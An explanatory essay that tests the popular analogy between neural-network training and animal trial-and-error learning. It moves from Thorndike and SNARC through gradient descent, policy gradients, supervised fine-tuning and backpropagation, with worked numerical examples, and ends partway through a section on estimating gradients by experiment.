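# Is training a neural network trial and error? The reinforcement analogy and gradient-based learning

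## The analogy and the claims it makes

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. Engineers train the network rather than writing out its behaviour in advance. They start with connections of random strength, run the network on many examples, and let an automatic procedure alter the connections slightly as it goes, until the output is good enough to use. Training produced the language models behind today's chatbots and the programs that recognise faces and play Go.

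People who explain training to newcomers often compare it to an animal learning from reward. On this account, a new network has no skill, so its first answers are guesses. When a guess succeeds, training strengthens the connections that were active in producing it, and when one fails, training weakens them. After millions of repetitions, the internal paths that led to success dominate, much as a rat learns to run straight to the food. The account implies that nobody needs to know how to do the task, as long as success can be recognised.

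Several things support the account. It explains why networks improve gradually and how they can acquire skills that their makers could never have programmed by hand. Researchers themselves use the words "reward" and "reinforcement". One of the first neural networks ever built did work this way, and even had a motor that turned up the successful connections. It is harder to say whether today's networks work this way, because the account combines several claims and there is more than one kind of training.

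### The law of effect

The idea comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1898 published experiments on hungry cats. He shut a cat in a box with food outside. The cat could open the door by, for example, clawing at a loop or turning a button, but it had no way of knowing that. It clawed, bit and squeezed at everything in reach until one of its movements happened to work the catch. Over repeated trials the useless movements dropped away. One cat took 160 seconds to escape a box with a loop on its first trial, then 30, 90 and 60 seconds on the next three. On the last eight of its 24 trials it never took more than ten. In another box, Thorndike opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned this too, although licking does nothing to open a door, and over time the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out.

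Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated the general principle in the form that psychologists still quote, the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, a response that brings satisfaction at once or soon after becomes more firmly connected with that situation and more likely to occur there again. If discomfort follows, the connection weakens and the response becomes less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. This definition makes the law easier to apply to machines because it doesn't depend on reports of feelings.

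The law came with conditions, and two of them recur in later discussions of how machines learn. The first is the delay between an action and its result. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors opened one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turned a button. The cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never learn in the last. The second condition is the animal's attention. A cat that nudges the button with its nose while busy clawing at a gap learns less about the nudge than a cat that was concentrating on it, because the successful movement is usually only part of what the animal is doing when the door opens.

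Thorndike also offered a hypothesis about what happens in the nervous system when an animal learns a behaviour. He proposed that the bond between a situation and a response consists of connections between nerve cells, and that a current is more likely to pass across a strong connection. Each cell, in his view, maintains the connections that favour its own life processes and weakens those that hinder them. "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones," he wrote. When people explain neural networks in everyday terms, they use his ideas about both responses and connections, and rarely mention that they are moving from one to the other.

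Besides the law of effect, Thorndike proposed a law of exercise, under which repetition strengthens a connection whether or not anything good follows. He held that the two laws together explained all learning. The popular comparison with neural networks draws only on the law of effect.

### SNARC, a machine that learned from a reward button

Computer scientists took up the idea as early as 1948, when Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system." Barto (2019) quotes the design in *Reinforcement Learning*, a retrospective on the field he helped found. When the machine had no settled action for a situation, it would choose one at random and record it tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. Turing did little further work on the design.

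Three years later two graduate students at Princeton built something similar out of hardware. Marvin Minsky, a mathematician who went on to co-found the AI laboratory at MIT, wanted to test a learning theory in the style of B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who had developed Thorndike's work into a science of reinforcement. Minsky, in *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, a recorded recollection, dates the work to the summer of 1951 and credits Dean Edmonds, a physics student, with the better knowledge of electronics. They named the machine SNARC, for stochastic neural-analog reinforcement calculator. It had about 40 units, filled racks the size of a grand piano, and had a plugboard on which the builders wired the units together at random. (Minsky called the units neurons. Each of them did the job of a synapse, the junction at which one nerve cell passes a signal to another.)

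In Web of Stories' *Show and tell*, a filmed interview from 2011, Minsky explained how a unit worked. The sequence ran as follows.

1. A signal reached the unit's input. A knob, physically a volume control, set the probability that the unit would pass the signal on. Turned fully down it gave a probability of zero, and turned fully up it gave one.
2. If the signal got through, it charged a capacitor, a component that stores electricity. The charge drained away over a few seconds, so for that time the unit held a trace of having fired.
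3. The operator watched what the whole machine did and, on seeing something good, pressed a button.
4. The button started a motor, which drove a chain running to all 40 knobs. Between the chain and each knob sat a magnetic clutch, and the clutch engaged only if the capacitor still held some charge.
5. The knobs with engaged clutches turned a little, which raised the probability that those units would pass a signal next time. A unit that had fired a moment ago moved further than one that had fired several seconds ago, and a unit that had not fired did not move at all.

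The capacitor was the short-term memory of the system and the knob the long-term memory. In the simplest mathematical version of such a rule, each reward moves the probability *p* a fixed fraction *a* of the remaining distance to one:

new *p* = *p* + *a* × (1 − *p*)

If *a* is 0.1, a unit that passes half of its signals will pass 55 per cent of them after one reward and 59.5 per cent after two. In SNARC, by contrast, the size of the step depended on how recently the unit had fired.

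In *Selected Publications of Marvin Minsky*, an annotated list of his own writings, Minsky summarized the machine's design by writing that, when "rewarded", it "facilitates recently-used pathways". This is also a concise summary of the everyday account of neural networks.

Minsky and Edmonds had SNARC learn a maze, and the signals that stood for rats made fewer wrong turns as the rewards accumulated. According to a 2019 article in The Scientist, it is unclear how the two read the machine's output. One theory is that they watched lights that traced a signal from a random starting place in the network to a finishing point. If so, the rat's route through the maze was the same as the signal's route through the wiring. In a modern network, the two are different. A language model that answers a question produces a sequence of words, its *trajectory*. Producing each word involves activity in a huge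 number of connected units, and a chain of these units from input to output is an *internal path*. Strengthening "the path that led to success" could mean strengthening either one, and much of the confusion about the analogy comes from this ambiguity.

SNARC learned slowly. Minsky said in the interview that it could learn some things but not others, and that after a few experiments he concluded the theory behind it was not good enough. In *Learning machine theories after SNARC*, he recalled that his doctoral thesis looked for a smarter machine, one that would predict what was going to happen and compare predictions, whereas SNARC had only responded at random.

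### How a modern network works and how it trains

A modern network is software, and its units are simpler than SNARC's. Each *unit* takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's *activation*, which becomes an input to other units. A weight is the strength of one connection. It plays roughly the same role as the knob in SNARC, but it sets how strongly a signal passes rather than how often. A weight can also be negative, in which case activity in one unit lowers the total in the next. Large language models have many billions of weights. Training changes the weights, while the network computes new activations for each input.

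To train a network one needs a number to improve. This is the *loss*, which is large when the output is bad and small when it is good. For each weight one can then work out how fast the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. The full list of these rates, one per weight, is the *gradient*. (An algorithm by the name of backpropagation computes the entire list in one sweep.) Training then applies the same rule to every weight:

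new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Here "gradient" means the entry for the weight being updated, and the step size is a small number that the engineers choose. The entry is positive if raising the weight would raise the loss, and negative if raising it would reduce the loss. Because of the minus sign, the rule lowers the weight in the first case and raises it in the second.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a unit that multiplies its input by a single weight, here 0.5. Given an input of 2, the unit outputs 1. If the correct output is 3 and the loss is the square of the difference, the loss is 4. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. On the same input, the unit now outputs 1.8, and the loss falls from 4 to 1.44. Training a large model repeats this step on many different examples,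 with billions of weights instead of one, and practical systems add refinements to this basic rule.

The main kinds of training for a language model all use this rule. They differ in where the loss comes from.

- *Pretraining* is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of existing text: given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the update raises the probability of "mat" if "mat" is what the writer put.
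- *Supervised fine-tuning* continues with a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developers want: someone writes a question together with a good answer, and the model trains to reproduce that answer.
- *Reinforcement learning* scores the model's own output: the model writes sixteen answers to a sum, a program checks each result, and the update makes answers like the correct ones more probable, often by a method known as the policy gradient.

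In pretraining, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.61, and if an update raises that probability to 0.5, the loss drops to about 0.69. Fine-tuning normally uses the same measure on the words of the example answer. Both are supervised training in the broad sense, where each example comes with a correct output, such as a photograph labeled with the name of the animal it shows.

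### Six claims in one comparison

"A network learns as an animal does, by trial and error" now breaks up into six claims that one can check separately.

1. *The learner tries varied responses.* Faced with the same situation, it does one thing on one occasion and something else on another, so that there are alternatives to choose from. SNARC's variety came from chance. Variety need not be random, though: Thorndike denied that any animal movement is, and thought that the cat's frantic scramble followed from its inherited nature.

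2. *Each outcome gets a score.* Some signal arrives after the response and depends on how well the response did. For the cats it was escape and food, for SNARC the press of a button. The person at the button did not have to know the way through the maze, only to see that the rat had arrived.

3. *The score is credited to whatever was active.* Working out which parts of a system deserve credit for a result is the problem of *credit assignment*, and both the cats and SNARC have a crude solution to it, in which credit goes to what happened most recently. In SNARC, a unit that fired just before the reward and contributed nothing gained as much as one that fired at the same moment and made all the difference.

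4. *Success strengthens what was active, and failure weakens it.* This claim concerns the direction of the change. Thorndike had evidence for the second half too. Two of his cats, in a box with a thumb latch, got out several times by luck but failed so often and for so long in between that they finally stopped trying, and he concluded that weariness and failure had checked their impulses more than the rare success had strengthened them.

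5. *What grows stronger existed beforehand.* An animal in difficulty, as Thorndike described it, responds with whatever its nature and its past have already connected with that kind of difficulty, and success selects one response from that stock. SNARC shows the same thing in hardware. The builders fixed the wiring before the first trial, and a reward could turn a knob but never add a wire. Learning, on this claim, picks something out and does not build anything new.

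6. *The result is a set of habits, or a desire for the reward.* Tellers of the story disagree about the ending. For Thorndike the relief of a difficulty acts only as a premium on the connection that brought it about, so the cat leaves the experiment with a stronger bond between box and claw. In everyday speech the cat has learned to want what lies outside, and people likewise say that a network trained on reward comes to want reward. The two versions predict different behaviour once the old act stops working. A creature of pure habit would go on clawing at the loop for a while, whereas one that wanted the fish would look for another way to get it.

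A process can satisfy some of these claims without satisfying the others. A thief who tries combinations on a lock varies his responses and sees clearly whether each one works, yet nothing is strengthened. If he does not write down his failures, his hundredth guess is no better than his first. Programs that imitate biological evolution come closer to satisfying all the claims. Barto likens reinforcement learning to natural selection, since both generate alternatives and select among them by their consequences. But he points out that evolutionary programs work on a population of candidates and do not typically link particular actions to particular situations, which is central to the law of effect. Even SNARC satisfies only half of the claim about strengthening and weakening. As Minsky described it in the interview, the machine had a button for reward but none for punishment, while Turing's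 design on paper had both.

A claim can also be true of a network's behaviour but false of what happens inside it. If a kind of answer becomes more common after reward, that does not show whether the connections that were active when the network produced the answer were strengthened. In principle, an update could make the answer more likely by weakening some of those connections, if they had been making it less likely.

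Whether a model learns by trial and error also depends on the kind of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and then receives a score for it. In pretraining, it predicts the next word in text that people have already written, and that word stays the same whatever the model predicts.

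## Being told how well you did and being told what was right

When a program marks a model's answer wrong, the mark doesn't show what the right answer was. When a model is predicting the next word of a text and the text continues with "mat", the model gets the right word. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook, call the mark *evaluative feedback* and the word *instructive feedback*. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the learner's response and indicates how good it was, but not whether a better one existed. Purely instructive feedback indicates the correct response, regardless of what the learner did.

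Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate evaluative feedback with a caller looking for a phone signal where coverage is poor. The caller walks about, watching the signal bars or asking "Do you hear me now?" Each reading shows how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk, so the caller has to keep moving and comparing. The search counts as learning because the caller remembers the good spot and goes straight there next time. With instructive feedback, the caller would have a list of example areas with the best spot in each.

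### Trial and error is not error correction

Neural networks learn by reducing an error, which Barto argues is different from learning by trial and error. In machine learning, an error is the mismatch between what the system produced and what it should have produced, so computing it requires knowing both. A reward is an evaluation from a critic, the field's word for whatever does the scoring, and the critic need not know what a correct response would look like. A film critic can dislike a film without any idea of how to improve it, and could even judge it by an audience's reactions without seeing it. Similarly, an observer can judge an arm movement while knowing nothing about the nerve signals that produced it.

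A critic may have access to the correct answer. For example, a program that marks arithmetic problems can compare each result with a stored solution. Its feedback is still evaluative if the learner receives only the mark.

A learner that is told only how well it did has to try alternatives and compare them. Barto calls this selectional learning, and he calls supervised learning instructional. The alternatives don't have to be random. A chess player can use everything she knows to pick an experimental move, as long as she can't be sure beforehand how it will turn out. But she has to try some moves that prove inferior, because she can only tell which move is better by comparing them. Barto and Dietterich contrast this with looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory. The reader can stop as soon as he sees the name, whereas nobody can recognise the best phone signal in town without having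 checked some worse ones.

Sutton and Barto measured what happens to a learner that stops trying alternatives too soon. They generated 2,000 problems, each with ten actions and noisy rewards, and gave the learner 1,000 tries at each. A learner that always took the action with the best record so far averaged a reward of about 1 per try, when the best possible was about 1.55. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its early samples of the best action had turned out badly, so it never tried that action again. A learner that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run. Supervised training does not have this difficulty, because the learner is given the right answer whether or not it would have tried it.

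### How researchers came to confuse the two

Barto came to the distinction in the late 1970s by reading the early work on learning machines. He found that many researchers had set out to build trial-and-error learners but had built something else.

He traces the confusion to Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who in 1954 simulated, on a digital computer, a neural network that learned from reward. Near the end of their paper, they hoped that a more complex learning rule would let such systems classify patterns and generalise to new ones. Their second paper, in 1955, dealt only with that problem. Pattern classification doesn't need evaluative feedback, because an experimenter with labelled patterns can supply the labels.

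The best-known networks of the next few years were also pattern classifiers. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron and ADALINE, a network by the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, both learned from labelled examples, though Sutton and Barto note that their inventors used the language of rewards and punishments. Widrow and Hoff's rule was:

change in weight = step size × (correct output − actual output) × input

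The unit with a single weight in the previous section followed this rule when its weight went from 0.5 to 0.9. (The factor of 2 that comes from squaring the error goes into the step size.)

Widrow and Hoff's procedure uses the correct output to calculate which way each weight should move and how far. In 1960 they compared it to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error experimentation with the structure of the worker". The comparison doesn't fit, because the procedure makes no experimental alterations. A boss who experimented would alter the worker, watch whether the work improved, and then keep or undo the alteration. Barto thinks the confusion is understandable, because the word "error" in "trial and error" is a historical accident. "Evaluation" or "test" would describe the process better.

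Two attempts to balance a pole hinged to a moving cart show the difference. In 1964 Widrow and Smith trained a controller using a teacher that could already balance the pole. In 1968 Donald Michie and his colleague Chambers gave their program only a failure signal, which came when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track, so the program had to determine which of its many pushes had been mistakes.

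Widrow later studied true trial-and-error learning. In 1973 he, Gupta and Maitra modified the Widrow-Hoff rule to learn from success and failure signals, and showed that it could learn to play blackjack. They called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to "learning with a teacher", and Sutton and Barto took the word "critic" from them. But the work was isolated, and trial-and-error learning remained rare in AI through the 1960s and 1970s.

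Sutton and Barto credit the revival of trial-and-error learning mainly to Harry Klopf, a physiologist who worked for the US Air Force. In 1972 Klopf proposed that every nerve cell is a hedonist, which adjusts its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain. Thorndike had guessed at something similar when he called learning an instinct of the neurones. Barto's first job in the field was on a project to assess Klopf's idea, and Sutton joined him there as a student. They concluded that the idea was worth pursuing, and that researchers had neglected this kind of learning partly because they thought they were already studying it.

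Sutton and Barto complain that the confusion persists in neural-network textbooks, some of which use "trial-and-error" to describe networks trained on labelled examples. The popular account does the same.

### The policy gradient

A simple trial-and-error learner can keep a probability for each response and adjust it after each reward. In the early 1960s Michie described one, made of matchboxes, that played noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position in the game and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. The operator drew a bead at random to choose the move. After the game he added beads to the boxes used, or took some away, depending on the result. A neural network can't learn in quite this way, because all its probabilities come from the same weights rather than from a separate box for each situation.

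Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to change the weights instead. Suppose a network can give several answers to a question, each with a probability *p*, and each answer would earn a reward *r*. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, the average over many attempts:

expected reward = sum over answers of *p* × *r*

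The derivation takes three steps.

1. For any weight *w*, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the sum over answers of *r* × (rate of change of *p*). Nobody can compute this sum directly without knowing the reward for every answer, and the learner finds out the reward only for the answer it gives.
2. By a standard rule of calculus, the rate of change of *p* equals *p* × (rate of change of ln *p*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The sum therefore becomes the sum over answers of *p* × [*r* × (rate of change of ln *p*)].
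3. That sum is an average of the quantity in square brackets, in which each answer counts as often as the network gives it. So the network can give one answer at random, according to its probabilities, and compute the quantity for that answer alone. A single result may be far off, but the average over many attempts is exactly right.

This gives the rule now known as the policy gradient ("policy" being the field's word for how a learner chooses its responses):

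change in *w* = step size × (reward − baseline) × rate of change of ln *p* for the answer given

The *baseline* is a number to compare the reward with, such as the average of past rewards. It can be any number that doesn't depend on which answer the network gave. Subtracting it from the reward doesn't affect the average update, because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to one, so their rates of change add up to zero. Williams proved that the average update points in a direction that increases the expected reward, and that if all weights have the same step size, it equals the step size times the gradient of the expected reward.

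His simplest case allows a direct comparison with error correction. Take a unit that outputs 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and leave out the baseline. With the usual S-shaped function that converts the unit's total input into a probability, the two rules are:

policy gradient: change in weight = step size × reward × (output given − *p*) × input

supervised: change in weight = step size × (correct output − *p*) × input

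Williams's rule replaces the correct output in the supervised rule with whatever output the unit produced by chance, and the reward determines how far to move towards that output. If the reward is zero, nothing changes. Earlier researchers called this kind of learning "reward-inaction". SNARC, which had a button for reward but none for punishment, worked on the same principle.

### An example with three answers

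Suppose a network gives three answers, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C is right. The network computes a score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If *p* is the probability of one answer, the rate of change of ln *p* is 1 − *p* with respect to that answer's own score, and minus the other answer's probability with respect to any other score. For C, this gives −0.7 for the score of A, −0.2 for the score of B and +0.9 for the score of C.

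The supervised loss is −ln *p* for the right answer, so supervised training moves the scores in proportion to (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9). With a step size of 1, one step raises the probability of C from 0.1 to about 0.32. The step involves no sampling and is the same every time from this starting point.

For the policy gradient, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the change in the three scores for each possible trial, again with a step size of 1. The last column uses a baseline of 0.1, the network's expected reward at this point.

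| Answer the network gives | How often | Supervised step | Policy gradient, no baseline | Policy gradient, baseline 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.7 | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.03, +0.02, +0.01) |
| B (wrong) | 0.2 | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) | (0, 0, 0) | (+0.07, −0.08, +0.01) |
| C (right) | 0.1 | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) | (−0.63, −0.18, +0.81) |
| Average | | (−0.7, −0.2, +0.9) | (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09) | (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09) |

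Without a baseline, the policy gradient makes the supervised step in one trial out of ten, on average, and does nothing in the other nine. Its average step therefore points in the same direction as the supervised step and is a tenth as long. But in about 35 per cent of runs of ten trials, the network never produces C and so ends the run unchanged.

Now suppose C starts with a probability of one in a million. The supervised step on its score is +0.999999, which is larger than before because a more surprising right answer produces a bigger correction. If there is only one wrong answer and the step size is 1, eight supervised steps take C from one in a million to about 0.72. In eight policy-gradient trials, the chance of at least one success is about eight in a million. After a million trials, there is a 37 per cent chance that C has never come up, in which case the network has learned nothing.

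A baseline lets the network learn from failures. In the last column of the table, a wrong answer loses some of its score and the other answers gain. But a failure shows only that the answer tried was bad. When the network tries A and fails, B gains twice as much as C, although B is wrong too. In the one-in-a-million case, a baseline equal to the average reward is only a millionth, so failures have almost no effect. With a larger baseline, such as 0.5, A's score would fall quickly after a failure, but B's would rise by almost as much. No baseline can make the average step towards C bigger.

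Baselines are more useful when the rewards are on an awkward scale. Suppose wrong answers earn 10 and the right one earns 11. Without a baseline, every answer is treated as a success. Each time the network tries A, the score of A goes up by 3 and that of C, the right answer, goes down by 1. The average change over many trials is still (−0.07, −0.02, +0.09), but it is what remains after much larger changes in opposite directions mostly cancel. A baseline of 10.1 brings back the last column of the table. Whether an outcome counts as a success, and so strengthens the response, depends on what the learner compares it with. Williams's theorem gives no reason to prefer one baseline to another, but Williams reports a general belief that comparing each reward with a running average of earlier ones works better than using no baseline.

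The two methods also agree on direction only when training on one question at a time. Training on many questions adds their steps together, and the two methods give the questions different amounts of influence. Suppose the network has a probability of 0.5 of answering one question correctly and 0.001 for another. The supervised steps on the scores of the right answers are 0.5 and 0.999, so the harder question has more influence. The average policy-gradient steps are 0.25 and about 0.001, so the easier question has about 250 times as much influence as the harder one. Because the same weights are used for both questions, the two methods can move the network as a whole in different directions.

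Barto and Dietterich point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement task by treating a small loss as a large reward, as in this example with its right-or-wrong mark. They see little reason to do so, because it makes the problem harder. The reverse is generally impossible, because a score on one answer doesn't show which answer would have scored best.

### Pretraining tries nothing

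During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words without choosing one. It is therefore inaccurate to say, as the usual description does, that the model guesses the next word, is told whether the guess was right, and adjusts. If the next word in the text is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, training raises the score of "mat" in proportion to 0.8 and lowers every other word's score in proportion to that word's own probability.

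The difference matters most at the start of training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives the right word a probability of roughly one in 50,000. If it had to find the word by sampling, it would need 50,000 attempts on average before it had anything to reinforce, and it would then have to repeat the search for the next word. When it learns from text, it takes almost the largest possible step towards the right word the first time.

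The text supplies the right word, even if one counts the model's predictions as tries because it gives every word a probability at once and is rewarded for the probability it gave the right one. A model that gave "mat" almost no chance still receives "mat" as the correction. In the three-answer example, a reinforcement learner in that position would probably have received nothing.

Supervised training can nevertheless be written as a form of reinforcement. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from the policy gradient and makes two changes. It takes the responses from a fixed dataset instead of sampling them from the model, and it sets the advantage (how much better a response is than average) to 1 every time. The result is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The formula still has the form of a policy gradient, but the law of effect no longer applies, because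 the learner didn't produce the response and the reward doesn't depend on how good it was.

Training on other people's answers can have side effects, because the supervised step is largest where the model gives the supplied words the lowest probability. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 38.0 to 48.0, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 73.9 to 54.4. They then added a limit borrowed from reinforcement learning, which stops training from raising a word's probability once it is 28 per cent above its value in an earlier copy of the model. With the limit, the mathematics average was 47.0 and the instruction score 73.0. This suggests that large changes to the model's probabilities caused the drop in the instruction score, though the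 limit applies to all such changes, not just those to words the model had rated unlikely.

### When reinforcement equals supervised training

Under some conditions, a policy gradient does the same thing as supervised training on the model's own successes. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) state this as a theorem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They studied a very small language model that had to find routes through a network of 100 points. Given a start and a destination, the model wrote a route one point at a time. A route earned a reward only if every step was valid and it reached the destination.

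The theorem says that the loss for the policy gradient is then identical to the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the correct routes among those the model has just generated. The reason is visible in the table above. A reward of 1 leaves the supervised step as it is, and a reward of 0 removes it. The conditions are strict:

- A correct route earns exactly 1 and an incorrect one exactly 0. With a baseline or a penalty, failures would change the weights too, and the equality would break down.
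- Nothing in the loss holds the model close to its starting point. Developers often add such a term, known as a KL penalty.
- The equality holds at each training step for the routes generated at that step. The model then changes and generates a new set.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the model's scores for the next point depend only on the current point and the destination. Their other theorems use this assumption, but the equality doesn't appear to need it, since it follows from the form of the loss.

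The remaining difference is where the data come from. The reinforcement learner generates its own routes, so it can find correct ones that were in no fixed dataset, and Wang and colleagues consider this the main reason it did better. This is real trial and error, even though each individual update looks like supervised training. Training can use a correct route only after the model has produced it, so the model started from supervised fine-tuning and could already find some.

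The two kinds of training also produce different results. Wang and colleagues prove that supervised training leads the model to reproduce the frequencies in its data. If three quarters of the example routes from a given point to a given destination pass through point K next, the trained model will go to K with a probability of 0.75. The policy gradient doesn't match such frequencies, because every correct route receives the same reward. It eliminated wrong routes on the training questions, but the variety of correct ones shrank too, and kept shrinking after the model was getting every training question right. A route that the model happens to use more often is rewarded more often, so it becomes more frequent still. A KL penalty preserved some of the variety but reduced accuracy.

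### Prediction error in animals

The popular account takes it for granted that animals, at least, learn by strengthening whatever succeeded. Psychologists of animal learning have found this incomplete. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a model of classical conditioning, the kind of learning in which Pavlov's dogs came to expect food at a signal. Each signal has a strength, which measures how far the animal expects the food when it perceives the signal. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes by the same rule:

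change in strength = learning rate × (food received − food predicted by all the signals present)

This is the Widrow-Hoff rule, apart from minor details. The strength of a signal corresponds to a weight, the food received is the correct output, and the prediction is the actual output. The input is 1 if the signal was present and 0 if it wasn't. Engineers developed the equation in 1960 to fit a network to labelled examples, twelve years before psychologists arrived at it while trying to describe how animals learn.

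The model explains blocking, the finding that animals learn little about a light added to a tone that already predicts food. Suppose the food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. When the tone alone comes before the food, its strength rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.36, then 0.488, and reaches about 0.99 after twenty trials. If the experimenter then presents the light with the tone before the same food, the error is only about 0.01, so the light gains almost nothing. If the light had been there from the start, it would have gained 0.2 on the first trial. A theory in which food strengthens whatever came just before it wrongly predicts that the light should gain strength in both cases.

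The Rescorla-Wagner model describes classical conditioning, in which the food comes whatever the animal does. It doesn't replace the law of effect, which applies when the animal has to act, as Thorndike's cats did to get out. But prediction errors also play a part in learning by trial and error. The running average that serves as a baseline in the policy gradient follows an equation of the same form. After each trial, it moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward just received. With this baseline, a reward that the learner fully expected changes nothing, even though it counts as a success.

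Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson combined the two kinds of learning in one system in 1983, and tested it on the pole and cart. One part, the actor, learned by trial and error how to push the cart. The other, the critic, learned to predict the penalty for dropping the pole, correcting each prediction by comparing it with the next. The difference between the two predictions is called the *temporal-difference error*. In the 1990s several groups of neuroscientists noticed that this error behaves much like the activity of dopamine-producing brain cells.

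## How credit reaches each weight

A prediction error shows that a response turned out better or worse than expected, but not which of the connections behind it should change. Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, his 1961 survey of the field. A chess player makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game but gets only one result at the end, and has to divide the credit for it among all those decisions.

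One could divide the credit for a win equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth of it. Minsky thought this could work only where the connections are largely independent of one another, and that machines of this kind are weak at solving problems. His example was a program by a researcher named Friedberg that tried to write 64-instruction programs for a very simple simulated computer. It filled the 64 places at random and ran the result. After a success, it made the same instructions more likely to appear in the same places again, which is the law of effect applied to the parts of a program. The machine learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but it took about 1,000 times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought it failed because an instruction achieves nothing alone, so only groups of instructions that work together can deserve credit.

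Credit assignment takes two forms, which *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, illustrates with chess. One can ask which moves won the game, or which nerve cells and connections contributed to the player's decisions. The first question is about credit across the steps of a sequence. This is the problem behind Thorndike's condition about delay, and it also arises when a language model receives one score for a long answer. The second is about credit across the parts of a network. It arises even when the response is a single step, such as naming the animal in a photograph, because every weight in the network may have influenced the name.

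### Backpropagation on two weights

In modern networks, the backpropagation algorithm calculates how much credit each part receives. A chain of two weights can show how it works. The input passes through the weight *w1* to a *hidden unit*, one between the input and the output. The hidden unit's activation then passes through the weight *w2* to the output unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit passes on its total unchanged.

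Suppose the input is 1, *w1* is 0.5 and *w2* is −2. In the *forward pass*, the hidden unit computes 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the output unit computes 0.5 × (−2) = −1. If the correct output is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (−1 − 1)² = 2. The *backward pass* then starts from the loss and works towards the input.

1. The loss changes at a rate of output − target = −2 as the output rises. A slightly higher output would therefore reduce the loss.
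2. Raising *w2* raises the output at a rate of 0.5, the activation of the hidden unit. The gradient for *w2* is −2 × 0.5 = −1.
3. Raising the hidden unit's activation changes the output at a rate of −2, the value of *w2*. The loss therefore changes at a rate of −2 × −2 = 4 as the hidden unit's activation rises.
4. Raising *w1* raises the hidden unit's activation at a rate of 1, the value of the input. The gradient for *w1* is 4 × 1 = 4.

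With a step size of 0.05, *w1* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and *w2* rises from −2 to −1.95. The output is now −0.585 and the loss is about 1.26.

Although the output was too low, *w1* has to fall, because *w2* is negative and a stronger signal from the hidden unit would lower the output further. If *w2* were positive and the output were still too low, *w1* would have to rise. The right change to a weight therefore depends on the weights that the signal passes through afterwards. SNARC's clutches did not receive this information.

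Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made the method famous and showed that hidden units trained this way come to represent useful features of a task. In a larger network, a unit may feed many others, and it usually bends its total with some function rather than passing it on unchanged. The backward pass then computes one number per unit, the *error signal*, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the unit's total rises:

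error signal of a unit = slope of its function × sum over the units it feeds of (connecting weight × their error signal)

gradient for a weight = activation of the sending unit × error signal of the receiving unit

The backward pass computes each error signal once and reuses it for every unit and weight further back, so the algorithm needs little computation.

This procedure involves no trials, although chance does enter training through the starting weights. Rumelhart and colleagues explain that if two hidden units started with identical weights, they would receive identical gradients and remain identical. Small random differences let them develop separately. But training doesn't try out several sets of starting weights and reinforce the best.

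Reinforcement learning normally relies on backpropagation too. The policy gradient requires the rate of change of ln *p* with respect to every weight in the network. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) notes that PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method, typically computes these rates by backpropagation. A language model trained this way learns by trial and error which answers to give, while the algorithm calculates how each weight affected the probability of the answer. So even here, the third claim of the popular account is wrong about the inside of the network, because training doesn't credit a connection simply for having been active.

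### Finding the same gradient by trial

One can also find the gradient by experiment. If *w1* goes from 0.5 to 0.51 and everything else stays the same, the output becomes −1.02 and the loss becomes 2.0402. Dividing the rise in loss, about 0.04, by the nudge of 0.01 gives about 4, the same gradient as backpropagation gave. Nudging *w2* from −2 to −1.99 lowers the loss by about 0.01, which gives a gradient of about −1.

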